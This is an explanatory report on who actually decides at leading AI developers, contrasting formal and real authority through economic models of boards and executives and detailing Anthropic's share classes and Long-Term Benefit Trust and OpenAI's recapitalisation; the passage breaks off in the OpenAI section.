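# Who really decides at AI developers: formal authority and actual decision-making under competitive pressure

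## What is the difference between having authority and making the decision?

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, which run products such as ChatGPT. Several of these companies have written rules that let certain people block decisions or dismiss the chief executive. Depending on the company, a board of directors, a trust, a nonprofit foundation or a safety committee may hold such powers, which may include holding back a new model. Having this authority does not always mean making the final decision. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Altman was back after pressure from staff and investors, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

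### How a company is governed

Corporate governance is the set of arrangements that determine who directs a company and who checks them. A classic account is the Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992), from a British inquiry held during a period of unexpected failures at major companies. In the standard arrangement, shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the strategy and supervises management. The chief executive and the other executives run the business.

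Many of the rules that matter for AI come from Delaware, the US state whose company law covers both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do. Shareholders have no right to give orders to the staff, but in most cases they can remove a director by majority vote, with or without a reason. So each level of the chain controls the next mainly by hiring and firing.

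Directors work from information that others give them, and Delaware law fully protects those who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide, tells directors that they must "rely on subordinates", that they need only the information material to the decision, and that they should read it critically. Courts step in only for something close to gross negligence. The Cadbury Committee observed that outside directors lack the executives' inside knowledge, and that their usefulness depends heavily on the quality of the information they get.

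The committee's remedy was a written list of matters that only the board may decide. Its minimum list included large acquisitions, capital projects and risk management policies. An AI developer that copied the list would probably send its biggest computing investments to the board, but nothing on the list obviously covers releasing a product.

### Nonprofit parents, public benefit corporations and supervoting shares

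AI developers have altered this arrangement in several ways, and each alteration touches a different part of the chain.

A nonprofit parent changes who picks the directors. Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* defines nonprofit control as a nonprofit's decisive influence over a for-profit company, usually through votes or the power to appoint its board. Some nonprofits control a business for the income, as with Novo Nordisk and Ikea. Others do it to hold the business to a social mission, and Eldar and Ørberg put OpenAI, before its 2025 restructuring, in that group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time. In the Danish companies that Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) studied, the nonprofits' boards appointed their own members, and nobody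 else could remove them. Such a board has no shareholders, and nobody above it notices if it stops paying attention. Eldar and Ørberg worry more about outside investors, who can put pressure on the managers of the business without formal control over it.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic both take this form, which changes the directors' duty but not necessarily who elects them. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects, but only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce this balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%, which is a small holding for a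 large institution investing in a listed AI developer.

A lawsuit against the directors of a public benefit corporation is hard to win, because directors meet their duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) describes the court's first ruling on these duties, made in July 2026. Shareholders had objected to a financing that would raise one group of investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The judge dismissed the claims and held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not simply get shareholders the best price. This legal form therefore gives directors room to put safety ahead of revenue, and about as much room to put revenue ahead of safety.

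Supervoting shares, which founders and managers usually hold, may carry 10 or even 50 votes each, while ordinary shares carry one, as FINRA's *Supervoters and Stocks* explains. SpaceX, the rocket company that now also develops AI models, went public in June 2026 with shares of this kind. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, report that Elon Musk has about 42% of the financial interest in the company and more than 80% of the votes. Musk, the chief executive, therefore controls the election of the directors who supervise him.

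### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), a standard treatment in economics, distinguishes formal authority from real authority. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, given by law, charter, contract or company policy. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the right.

Their opening example is the corporate hierarchy. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose. Formal authority runs down from the shareholders, but an engineer or product manager several levels below can end up with real authority.

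A boss with formal authority can always overturn a subordinate's choice. But if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly what the boss wants, overturning it is risky, so the boss sensibly approves it, and nobody breaks a rule. Aghion and Tirole, who also modeled the idea mathematically, call this rubber-stamping, meaning approval by someone who knows too little to choose differently. They distinguish it from cases where a boss who could judge the matter lets it go because it is minor, and saves intervention for things that count. The two look alike from the outside, so if a board has never blocked a release, outsiders can't tell from the number of vetoes whether it is ignorant or content. Aghion and Tirole also caution against counting vetoes because people don't bother to propose what they expect the boss to reject.

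### The decisions at stake

"Deciding on safety" at an AI developer covers at least five separate decisions, and different people may hold each of them.

- Whether to start a large training run, the long and expensive computation that produces or improves a model, and whether to carry on with it. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold while it tried smaller ones first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).
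- Whether staff may use the model. This comes before any customer sees it, and it carries risks of its own. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company described how limited internal use of one model turned up failures that its tests had missed, after which it paused access.
- Whether to release the model to the public. At OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate makes this decision after advice from an internal group, Stokel-Walker writes, although a committee of the Foundation can order a halt. Anthropic's share prospectus does not make clear who has the last word.
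- When to release it. A launch date may come out of a contract, a sales plan or a rival's announcement, and it is quite possible that nobody ever puts it to a vote.
- How much testing is enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out separate stages for research, internal use and public use, with a safety review before a model moves on. Staff judge at each stage whether the protections suffice. The company adds that the internal advisory group and the Foundation's committee "may" review or oversee those judgments, which is weaker than "must".

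Testing takes time, so whoever sets the release date early also largely determines how much testing the model will get.

### Three tests for real authority

The knowledge test, which comes from Aghion and Tirole, is whether a person knew enough to choose differently. Someone who could not have told a good proposal from a bad one did not control the outcome, even if the minutes record the decision as theirs.

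The agenda test concerns who set the options and the date. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who see the annual report only once it is finished and have little choice but to accept it. They also show that the more urgent a decision is, the less carefully the boss checks it. Anyone who can make a decision urgent, or leave only one practical option, holds some of the power over it.

Another test, the stopping test, is who could have stopped the decision and would have accepted the consequences of doing so. Aghion and Tirole describe arrangements in which a subordinate may start a project without permission, and the boss can still reverse it but would lose a lot by doing so. The boss then steps in only when letting the project continue looks worse than reversing it, so the right to stop is real only above a certain level of harm. The test also covers people with no formal right to stop the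 decision, such as staff who could refuse to do the work or a partner who could withdraw.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer signs a contract in March with a cloud-computing partner that sets 1 June as the launch date for the next model. The safety team has planned eight weeks of tests. Training overruns by a month and leaves them four, so they drop the slowest tests, in which the model works alone for days at a time. Company policy requires the board to approve every model release. On 28 May the directors receive a long report with two options: launch on 1 June with extra monitoring, or launch on 1 June without one of the features. The report accurately lists no finding that should block the launch, but nobody ran the tests most likely to produce one. On 30 May the board votes unanimously for extra monitoring.

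The board had the formal authority, but it does badly on the knowledge test. The head of testing knew what was missing, the chief executive knew that the schedule had shrunk, and the directors knew neither. The board does no better on the agenda test, because the chief executive and the partner chose the date, the safety team wrote the options to fit it, and nobody listed delay as an option. The results of the stopping test are more mixed. The directors could have voted no, but that would have meant a broken contract and a row with the chief executive. They would probably have accepted that over a serious finding but not over a vague unease. The head of testing could have refused to sign the report, and might have lost the job over it. The partner could perhaps have moved the date fairly easily if anyone had asked. On balance, the chief executive made most of this decision in March, the partner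 some of it, and the board very little.

In a second version of this example, the directors see the test plan in March and approve the launch date only on condition that the team finishes every test. Training ends on schedule, the tests come back clean, and the board votes yes on 30 May. The vote and the launch date are the same as in the first version, and a newspaper would report them the same way, but this time the board made the decision. Telling the two versions apart requires knowing who saw what and when, and companies rarely publish such records.

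### Why a gap is not always a fault

A gap between formal and real authority can reflect ordinary delegation rather than a failure. A board that insisted on repeating every safety test itself would be slow and would do the tests worse than the people it employs. Aghion and Tirole argue that people put more effort into finding good projects when they expect their proposals to survive, so a boss who interferes constantly ends up with fewer proposals worth approving. Subordinates who fear being overruled may also withhold information, which would be a serious problem if it concerned a dangerous model.

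Their argument has limits, though. Delegation suits decisions that matter little to the person at the top, or that the subordinate can be trusted with. It is less suitable when the subordinate's preferred choice would leave others much worse off, so companies tend to keep decisions about long-term investment and anything that affects the whole firm at headquarters. Releasing a model that might cause serious harm outside the company looks much more like those decisions than like a purchasing order. A board can reasonably let staff run the tests, but it is harder to defend letting them decide what counts as a pass.

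Formal and real authority largely coincide when one person holds the votes, the chief executive's job and the final say on releases, but it is much less certain that decisions improve. Adams and Ferreira reviewed two decades of research on supervoting shares and found the evidence on company value inconclusive. Some theory favours such shares because a better leader can take control by buying fewer of them. But Adams and Ferreira point out that any arrangement that protects the right visionaries will also protect the wrong ones. The research they reviewed is mostly about value to investors, so it provides little evidence about risks to everyone else. The Cadbury Committee was firmer, recommending that no individual should have "unfettered powers of decision".

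Concentrating votes in one person does not solve the knowledge problem either. A founder with 80% of the votes who does not know which tests the team dropped is in the same position as the directors on 30 May, except that no one can overrule the founder.

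## Why do people with the right to decide so often approve what others have chosen?

The directors in the 30 May example were sensible to vote yes, given what they knew. The report in front of them was accurate, and they had no better plan of their own. Aghion and Tirole built a small mathematical model of this kind of approval, partly with boards and their management in mind. The model helps separate cases in which approving other people's choices does little harm from those in which it does a lot.

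### How the model works

A board has formal authority over a decision, and a chief executive works for it. At most one of several possible projects can go ahead, and at the start they all look alike. At least one would be very bad for the board, and at least one for the chief executive, so neither wants to pick blindly. If no project goes ahead, neither gains or loses anything.

Each side then tries to find out what the projects are worth, and learns either everything or nothing. The board learns everything with probability E, and management (the chief executive and everyone below) with probability e. Raising either probability takes more effort. The board's favourite project is worth B to the board, and management's favourite is worth b to management, perhaps through career prospects.

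In the simplest version, α (alpha) is the chance that management and the board favour the same project. Management's favourite is worth B to the board if they do and nothing if they don't, so on average it is worth αB. This α measures congruence, meaning how far the proposal a subordinate prefers also serves the person who must approve it.

Management now makes a proposal and the board decides. With probability E the board knows the facts, picks its own favourite and gets B, whatever management proposed. With probability (1 − E)e only management knows the facts. The board then rubber-stamps, because the proposal is worth αB on average while anything the board picked for itself might be the very bad project. In those cases management has real authority. If neither side knows anything, nothing happens. The board's expected payoff is therefore

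EB + (1 − E)eαB − the board's cost of learning.

Each side puts in effort up to the point where a little more would cost as much as it brings in. For the board, that point is where

(1 − αe)B = the marginal cost of raising E.

Knowledge is worth B to the board, but ignorance is already worth αeB, since management may well turn up something decent. Directors with able, like-minded managers therefore have little reason to study. For management the condition is

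(1 − E)b = the marginal cost of raising e.

So a higher E lowers e, as in the earlier point about bosses who interfere too much. Some evidence for this comes from outside the boardroom. Malenko's (2023) survey, *Information Flows, Organizational Structure, and Corporate Governance*, describes a reform that moved lending decisions in Chinese banks from committees to individual loan officers. Afterwards, the officers' ratings of borrowers predicted loan outcomes better.

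Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and closer checking improves behaviour. The board of an AI developer faces both situations. Choosing which model to build next depends on initiative from staff, which directors may discourage by interfering. Checking whether staff ran every test on an agreed list is closer to monitoring, so the board risks little by doing it.

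### A worked example

Suppose B and b both equal 1, and the burden of learning is kE²/2 for the board and e²/2 for management. The two conditions become 1 − αe = kE and e = 1 − E, so E = (1 − α)/(k − α). A higher k means that learning is harder for the board, for example because the directors have less time.

| α | k | Chance that the board knows the facts (E) | Chance that management's choice goes ahead | Value of the outcome to the board | Board's payoff after the cost of learning |
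|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1/3 | 44% | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1/7 | 73% | 0.510 | 0.469 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.47 | 28% | 0.501 | 0.277 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.23 | 59% | 0.290 | 0.183 |

When the board and management want much the same thing, the board loses little by giving up control, and it can even gain. With α at 0.5, raising k from 2 to 4 gives management most of the decisions and leaves the board slightly better off. Management works harder (e rises from 0.67 to 0.86), so fewer opportunities are missed, and the directors do much less reading. With α at 0.1, where the two sides' interests differ more, the same change cuts the board's payoff by about a third. The board breaks even at an α of roughly 0.4.

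The small gain at α = 0.5 comes entirely from the effort that the directors save. The outcome itself gets worse, falling from 0.556 to 0.510. People outside the company who live with the results don't benefit from the directors' saved effort, even if they want exactly what the board wants. In this example, a less informed board can produce a better outcome only if α is above one half.

α can also vary between decisions within one company. A chief executive and a board may agree almost completely on which customers to serve but disagree sharply on whether to miss a launch date for another month of testing. The directors could then reasonably approve the product plan as proposed, but do badly by approving the launch date the same way. Malenko reports that, in theory, the answer for large conflicts of interest is clear. An influential paper by Wouter Dessein shows that the person at the top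 should keep the decision, because the harm an unbiased but uninformed decision-maker can do is limited, while the harm from a biased one grows with the bias.

### What keeps a board uninformed

Overload is the most obvious cause, since a superior with many subordinates has less attention for each. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-designed firm always overloads its superiors a little, because subordinates work harder when they can see that the boss has no time to interfere. Simply promising to spend less time on oversight would not work, they note, because nobody would believe it. But the superior benefits from the extra initiative only to the extent that their interests align (α in the model). If interests diverge, an overloaded board gets more effort on projects it would not have chosen.

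Urgency is another reason. Aghion and Tirole consider a product that earns money only until a better substitute reaches the market, so each day spent checking it is a day of lost income. A superior who trusts the subordinate enough does not check at all. A rival's coming launch is a deadline of this kind. Aghion and Tirole also suspect that subordinates whose proposals don't suit the boss may hold them back until little time remains for scrutiny, while those whose proposals do have no reason to wait. If so, a late proposal deserves more scrutiny than an early one, though they did not work this case out formally.

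Having several superiors can strengthen or weaken oversight. If many owners share the proceeds, each is tempted to leave the reading to the others, and when the effort of learning more rises as it does in the worked example, the group ends up knowing less. If that effort rises very steeply, so that each person can easily take a first look but not do much more, extra people help. Superiors who want different things may veto more and check more carefully, but a clever subordinate may also play them off against each other.

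A good bonus also increases a manager's real authority, because the manager works harder and the superior, expecting better proposals, checks less. Aghion and Tirole mention General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the mature businesses through budgets and bonuses but stayed closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, whose results were harder to measure. The safety of a new AI model also seems hard to measure, which would be a reason for senior management to stay closely involved.

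Well-informed bosses who let minor matters go may be building a reputation for restraint to encourage their subordinates to take initiative. This works only when they deal with each other repeatedly, because in a single encounter an informed boss would always overrule a choice they disagreed with.

### Why management may keep quiet

Management can add to the ignorance that comes from the board's lack of time or effort. Suppose the chief executive already holds information that would make the board's own inquiries easier. Sharing it raises E, so the board picks its own favourite more often. That favourite is worth βb to management on average, where β (beta) is congruence seen from management's side. Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate gains from an informed superior only if β is greater than e, that is, if the subordinate expects more from the boss's choice than from the chance of getting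 the proposal through unseen.

Suppose, in the worked example, that a good briefing would lower k from 4 to 2, and that β equals α. When both are 0.5, the briefing would reduce management's payoff from 0.439 to 0.389, so management keeps quiet, and the board loses nothing as a result. When both are 0.1, the briefing would reduce management's payoff from 0.319 to 0.186 but raise the board's from 0.183 to 0.277. Management therefore has more reason to keep quiet when the board has more to gain from a briefing.

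Douglas (1934), in *Directors Who Do Not Direct*, describes a case at the Texas Corporation, an American oil company. In 1930 its executive committee authorised help for officers and employees whose debts had become a problem when share prices collapsed. The president told the secretary not to report this to the full board. Loans reached more than $2.5 million, and several directors learned of them only when a shareholder committee investigated.

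One response is to give the chief executive a less threatening board. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a chief executive who gets better advice by sharing information but is also supervised more closely as a result. An independent board supervises hardest, so shareholders may do better with a friendlier one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) describes a related model in which shareholders combine friendly directors with a generous grant of shares to curb the executive's wish for a bigger company. Malenko notes newer work that points the other way. For instance, friendliness can reduce the flow of information if the board also uses what it hears to decide whether to fire the chief executive. These arguments concern value to shareholders, and a board that is well informed but never objects is not much of an improvement for safety decisions.

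An adviser's bias also affects how useful their advice is on when to act. Malenko summarises a 2016 paper by Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko on decisions such as when to launch a product. A board can use the advice of someone who prefers to wait, because by the time that adviser calls the product ready, the board also wants to launch and cannot go back to an earlier date. An adviser who prefers to launch early will call the product ready too soon, and the board has to discount this advice because it can still wait. On this logic, a head of testing who habitually asks for more time is a better guide to readiness than a chief executive who is keen to launch. The 2016 paper adds that an eager manager's advice may be so uninformative that the board does better to let the manager decide, presumably while the damage from launching early stays modest. Malenko knew of no empirical test of either result.

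### Reversing a decision already under way

The stopping test drew on what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the board can reverse a project only after management has started it. Suppose the cost of reversal, c, is 5, and the board's stake, B in the model, is 2 in some cases and 10 in others. A board that finds management on the wrong project lets it continue when the stake is 2, because it would spend 5 to gain 2. It steps in when the stake is 10. If c were 12, the board would never step in, even though it had the right to.

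Removing an executive can require severance pay or a public fight. *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) describes such a fight at Standard Oil of Indiana. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5% of the votes and had been in substantial control for years. When he asked the chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused and denied him use of the company's machinery for collecting shareholders' votes. Rockefeller had to write to the shareholders himself, at considerable expense, and four days before the 1929 election both sides claimed to be ahead. He won with 59% of all the votes, and Stewart left, but he probably succeeded only because he was a Rockefeller. OpenAI's directors also tried to remove the person running their company, in 2023, but could not make their decision last.

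Management can influence c. In a model by Doron Levit that Malenko describes, a chief executive who has little fear of the board intervening makes more extreme decisions so that they are harder to undo. If intervention would hurt the chief executive badly, the threat has the opposite effect, and the executive listens to the board's advice to avoid intervention. Time also changes c. In the 30 May example, moving the launch would have taken a conversation in March, but by the end of May it meant breaking a contract. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that anyone can copy and run, the release can hardly be reversed.

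### Threats to leave, and projects that do harm

In the basic model, a board that knows the facts always gets its way, and nobody can resign or withdraw money. Aghion and Tirole say they didn't need an exit option because every decision in their model leaves both sides at least as well off, on average, as doing nothing. They note that a right to quit would be a natural addition if the superior's preferred project could seriously hurt the subordinate.

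Exit threats matter a great deal at a company that depends on a few hundred researchers and a handful of investors. An exit threat is a credible threat to withdraw money, labour, computing power or business unless a decision changes, and it can make even a well-informed board give in. The directors know that the proposal is poor, but they approve it because they would lose more if people left than they would gain by refusing. The minutes would look the same if the board had approved the proposal out of ignorance, but a better briefing would help only in that case.

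The other weak point is the assumption that an uninformed board loses nothing on average by approving. Directors who know nothing should approve only if that holds, and it may not hold for dangerous releases. Suppose a good release gains 1 and a bad one loses 100. Directors who cannot tell them apart should approve only if fewer than about one release in a hundred is bad. If two in a hundred are bad, approving every release loses about 1 per release on average, and the board would do better to block them all, even though 98 in a hundred are good.

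In a note, Aghion and Tirole suggest a better answer than blocking everything. If one of the plausible projects would cost the board money, and management can prove which one, an uninformed board can withhold approval until management produces evidence that rules that project out. The directors don't need to know which project is best as long as they can check the proof, so their formal authority keeps some force even when E is zero. In the 30 May example, the directors could have made approval conditional on the missing long tests. The method fails if they can get only management's word.

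Aghion and Tirole also note that a manager who already knows of an option that suits management and hurts the board may investigate less once given the final say, because a satisfactory choice is already available. "Launch now" could easily be such an option. Aghion and Tirole suggest ruling the option out in advance, or giving the board a veto that applies in specified circumstances.

Directors also judge a decision by their own payoffs. If they count only the firm's losses, approving a release that would harm people outside the company may look safe to them when it isn't safe for others. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a duty to weigh other people's interests, which could in principle correct this, but courts give them wide discretion in how they do so.

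### Boards that managers choose

Aghion and Tirole also take the board as given, although managers have often had a large say in who sits on it. The classic work on this is Berle and Means (1932), *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, credit it with the first systematic evidence that the people running large American companies often owned a trivial share of them.

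Means had published much of the evidence a year earlier. He sorted the 200 largest American companies at the end of 1929 by who actually had the power to choose the directors. Managers had this power in 44% of the companies, which held 58% of the group's wealth. Owners of half or more of the stock had it in only 11%. He admitted that many of the classifications were careful guesses. At the Pennsylvania Railroad the largest shareholder had about a third of 1% of the stock, so no single shareholder's vote counted for much. Means wrote that shareholders played the part of a rubber stamp. They could stay away or sign a proxy, a form that passed their votes to a committee appointed by the managers, who could thus "virtually dictate their own successors".

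Berle and Means thought the main danger was managers enriching themselves, and looked to the law to stop it. Economists from the 1970s on worried more about waste, and relied on executive pay, creditors and takeovers to limit it. Neither remedy does much about a profitable decision that harms outsiders. For example, managers who release an unsafe model that sells well have little reason to fear a takeover, because takeovers threaten managers who waste shareholders' money.

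Independent directors do not solve the problem either, since they still depend on managers for information. Jensen (1993), in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and Control Systems*, wrote that the chief executive almost always sets the board's agenda and decides what information it gets, and that boards value politeness over frankness. He cited a study in which annual chief executive turnover rose from 3% to 6% after two years of very poor performance, and thought this response too small and too late. The model also treats the board as a single decision-maker. Malenko describes work by Vincent Warther in which a director who opposes the chief executive alone is penalised. The board may then vote unanimously for the status quo even though most directors privately want a change, until one of them speaks up and the rest follow.

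Minutes of real board meetings give a more mixed picture. *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) studied the minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the state had a substantial stake. The boards saw only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed, and disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. Yet in 63% of the meetings they asked for more information, took some initiative or departed from the chief executive's line at least once. Malenko also cites minutes from 39 listed Chinese companies, where proposals often went through several rounds before approval and boards frequently made major changes to them, so a unanimous vote could follow several drafts that the directors had sent back.

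## Who holds the formal power at the leading AI developers?

Means classified the largest American companies by asking who could choose their directors. For AI developers, it also helps to ask who can dismiss the chief executive and who can change the company's rules. At SpaceX, Elon Musk can do all three. At Anthropic, these powers depend on several classes of shares and a trust agreement that the company had still not published in October 2026.

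The table shows the position after Anthropic's listing in November 2026. "The Trust" is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to elect and remove a majority of its directors. The Trust has no financial stake in the company.

| Developer | Who elects the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can change these rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust elects three of seven. Shareholders elect three, and the founders cast 50.1% of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee must consent. | The board | The founders, for most rules. The Trust must agree to give up its share, but some combination of shareholders can override the Trust. |
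| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, whose own board chooses its members | The for-profit company's board, which the Foundation can replace | The Foundation, within its undertakings to two state attorneys general |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes. | Alphabet's management, for the head of DeepMind; Alphabet's board, for its own chief executive | Page and Brin, if they agree |
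| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | Nobody, without Zuckerberg's consent | Zuckerberg |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk, with more than 80% of the votes | Nobody, without Musk's consent | Musk |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, with about 84% of the company in 2024 | Nobody, without Liang's consent | Liang |

### Anthropic's founders and its Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public at $83 a share and has traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. Its S-1, the registration document for a US public offering, sets out five classes of shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers most of them. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together can never hold more than 49.9% of the vote. A single Class F share carries the other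 50.1% on almost everything that shareholders decide. Seven co-founders hold it through Founder LLC, and it gives them no extra claim on profits.

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four of them control the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs the support of three other founders to win a shareholder vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share follows the Class A vote.

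The founders own far less of the company than they control. The holdings that Financial Express reproduces from the prospectus total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options and awards. Lichtenberg puts a separate block of 846.8 million shares at about 5% of the company, so the founders own roughly 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of that, but would keep control after doing so. The Class F share lapses only after Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. A founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted.

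Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but no votes except where the law requires them. Their influence comes from the money and computing power they provide.

The Trust holds the single Class T share, which has no claim on profits. According to an Associated Press report, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders elect three, with the founders casting most of the votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The Trust's hold on the board is therefore less secure than Anthropic's prospectus suggests when it describes the Trust as electing a majority. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's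 sister, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL. Nasdaq normally requires that committee's members to be independent directors, but it exempts companies with a controlling holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board.

If Anthropic's trustees decided that Dario Amodei was about to release a model that was too dangerous, they would have no vote on the release. They couldn't dismiss him either, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in 2023 in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, so they would have to persuade directors to do it. If the Trust's three directors voted to dismiss him and the three that the founders elected voted against, the seventh director would decide. If that director sided with Amodei, the trustees could not choose another without the committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told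 the Associated Press that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

An empty seat also helps the chief executive, because a tied motion to dismiss him fails. Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three Trust directors on a board of six. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could also break ties on other matters if he sat on the board and had no conflict of interest.

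Outsiders disagreed about which directors the Trust had elected and which the shareholders had elected. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) listed Daniela Amodei among the Trust's four directors as of April 2026, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, among the shareholders' three. By October, loops listed Liddell as a Trust director and Amodei as a shareholder director, having inferred Liddell's position by elimination. If Fried and Reiter were right, one of the Trust's directors was a co-founder and senior executive of the company that the Trust was supposed to check.

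Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Of the first five, whom Anthropic selected, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still there in October 2026. The others were the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and one seat was vacant. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center and the original trustee closest to technical safety work, had left. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought the Trust looked "like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with this background can probably tell whether a director is independent and competent, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the company had tested a model properly,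 and would need someone inside to tell them.

### Who can override the Trust?

Two documents protect the Trust to different degrees. One is the certificate of incorporation, Anthropic's public charter. According to loops, the September 2026 version barred anyone from converting the Class T share into ordinary stock without the agreement of the Trust and large majorities of several other classes. The Class T share has no expiry date.

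The other document is the trust agreement. Lawyers who advised on the Trust's design wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as a failsafe for investors. The required majority would rise as the technology grew more powerful, but the lawyers gave no figure. The charter contains no such mechanism, so loops concluded that it must be in the trust agreement.

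Accounts differ on what the S-1 changed. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Others say that overruling it takes 85% of the shareholder vote. The S-1 also creates Class E shares for employees other than the founders, which have no claim on profits and vote only on limited matters. Overruling the Trust may be one of those matters, which would fit Mowshowitz's reading and explain why the class exists. The two accounts could also describe the same rule if the employees' shares carry a large vote on this question.

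Even without the agreement, we can estimate the founders' voting power. If the threshold is 85% of ordinary votes and the Class F share counts, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Investors could not reach 85% without the founders even if they all voted together. The founders' votes would also be needed under Mowshowitz's version. So the founders have probably gained a veto over any attempt by investors to remove the Trust, and a large part of the power to remove it themselves.

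This changes an argument that began before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The main concern then was investors who wanted more profit. Investors now look like a smaller danger than the people who run the company. The Trust is also meant to check those people, and several of them now vote the Class F share.

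Fried and Reiter offer the best reply. They call the override a "kill switch" and think it makes the trustees more cautious without making them useless. They argue that investors would be unlikely to use it when humanity was actually at risk, and that even those who wanted to might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. They expect investors to use it, if at all, against trustees most people consider unreasonable.

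Fried and Reiter also use Ben & Jerry's as an example of what can happen when nobody can remove a company's overseers. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to a board whose independent directors chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's agreement. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the fight that followed, and in 2022 it gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter admit that two companies, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, are a very small sample, but the case is a fair warning that such overseers may also do harm.

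The reply answers the old objection, about the override, better than the new one, about the seventh director. An override is public, and if the founders need employees' votes to carry it out, staff who side with the trustees could refuse. But the founders would seldom need an override. In an ordinary dispute over a release or a launch date, they need only the seventh director to vote with the chief executive and the nominating committee to reject a replacement. That seat therefore probably matters more than the override, and it has received much less attention.

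The Trust's position should improve as founders leave. Once the Class F share lapses, ordinary shareholders will elect the remaining directors, but the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL. An unhappy majority of investors could then replace only some of the directors each year, and the Trust would hold more power than any other single party, though this might be decades away.

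### OpenAI after the 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and removed the cap on investors' profits. According to Fried and Reiter, the OpenAI Foundation received 26% of the shares and a right to more if the company reached a certain valuation. Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

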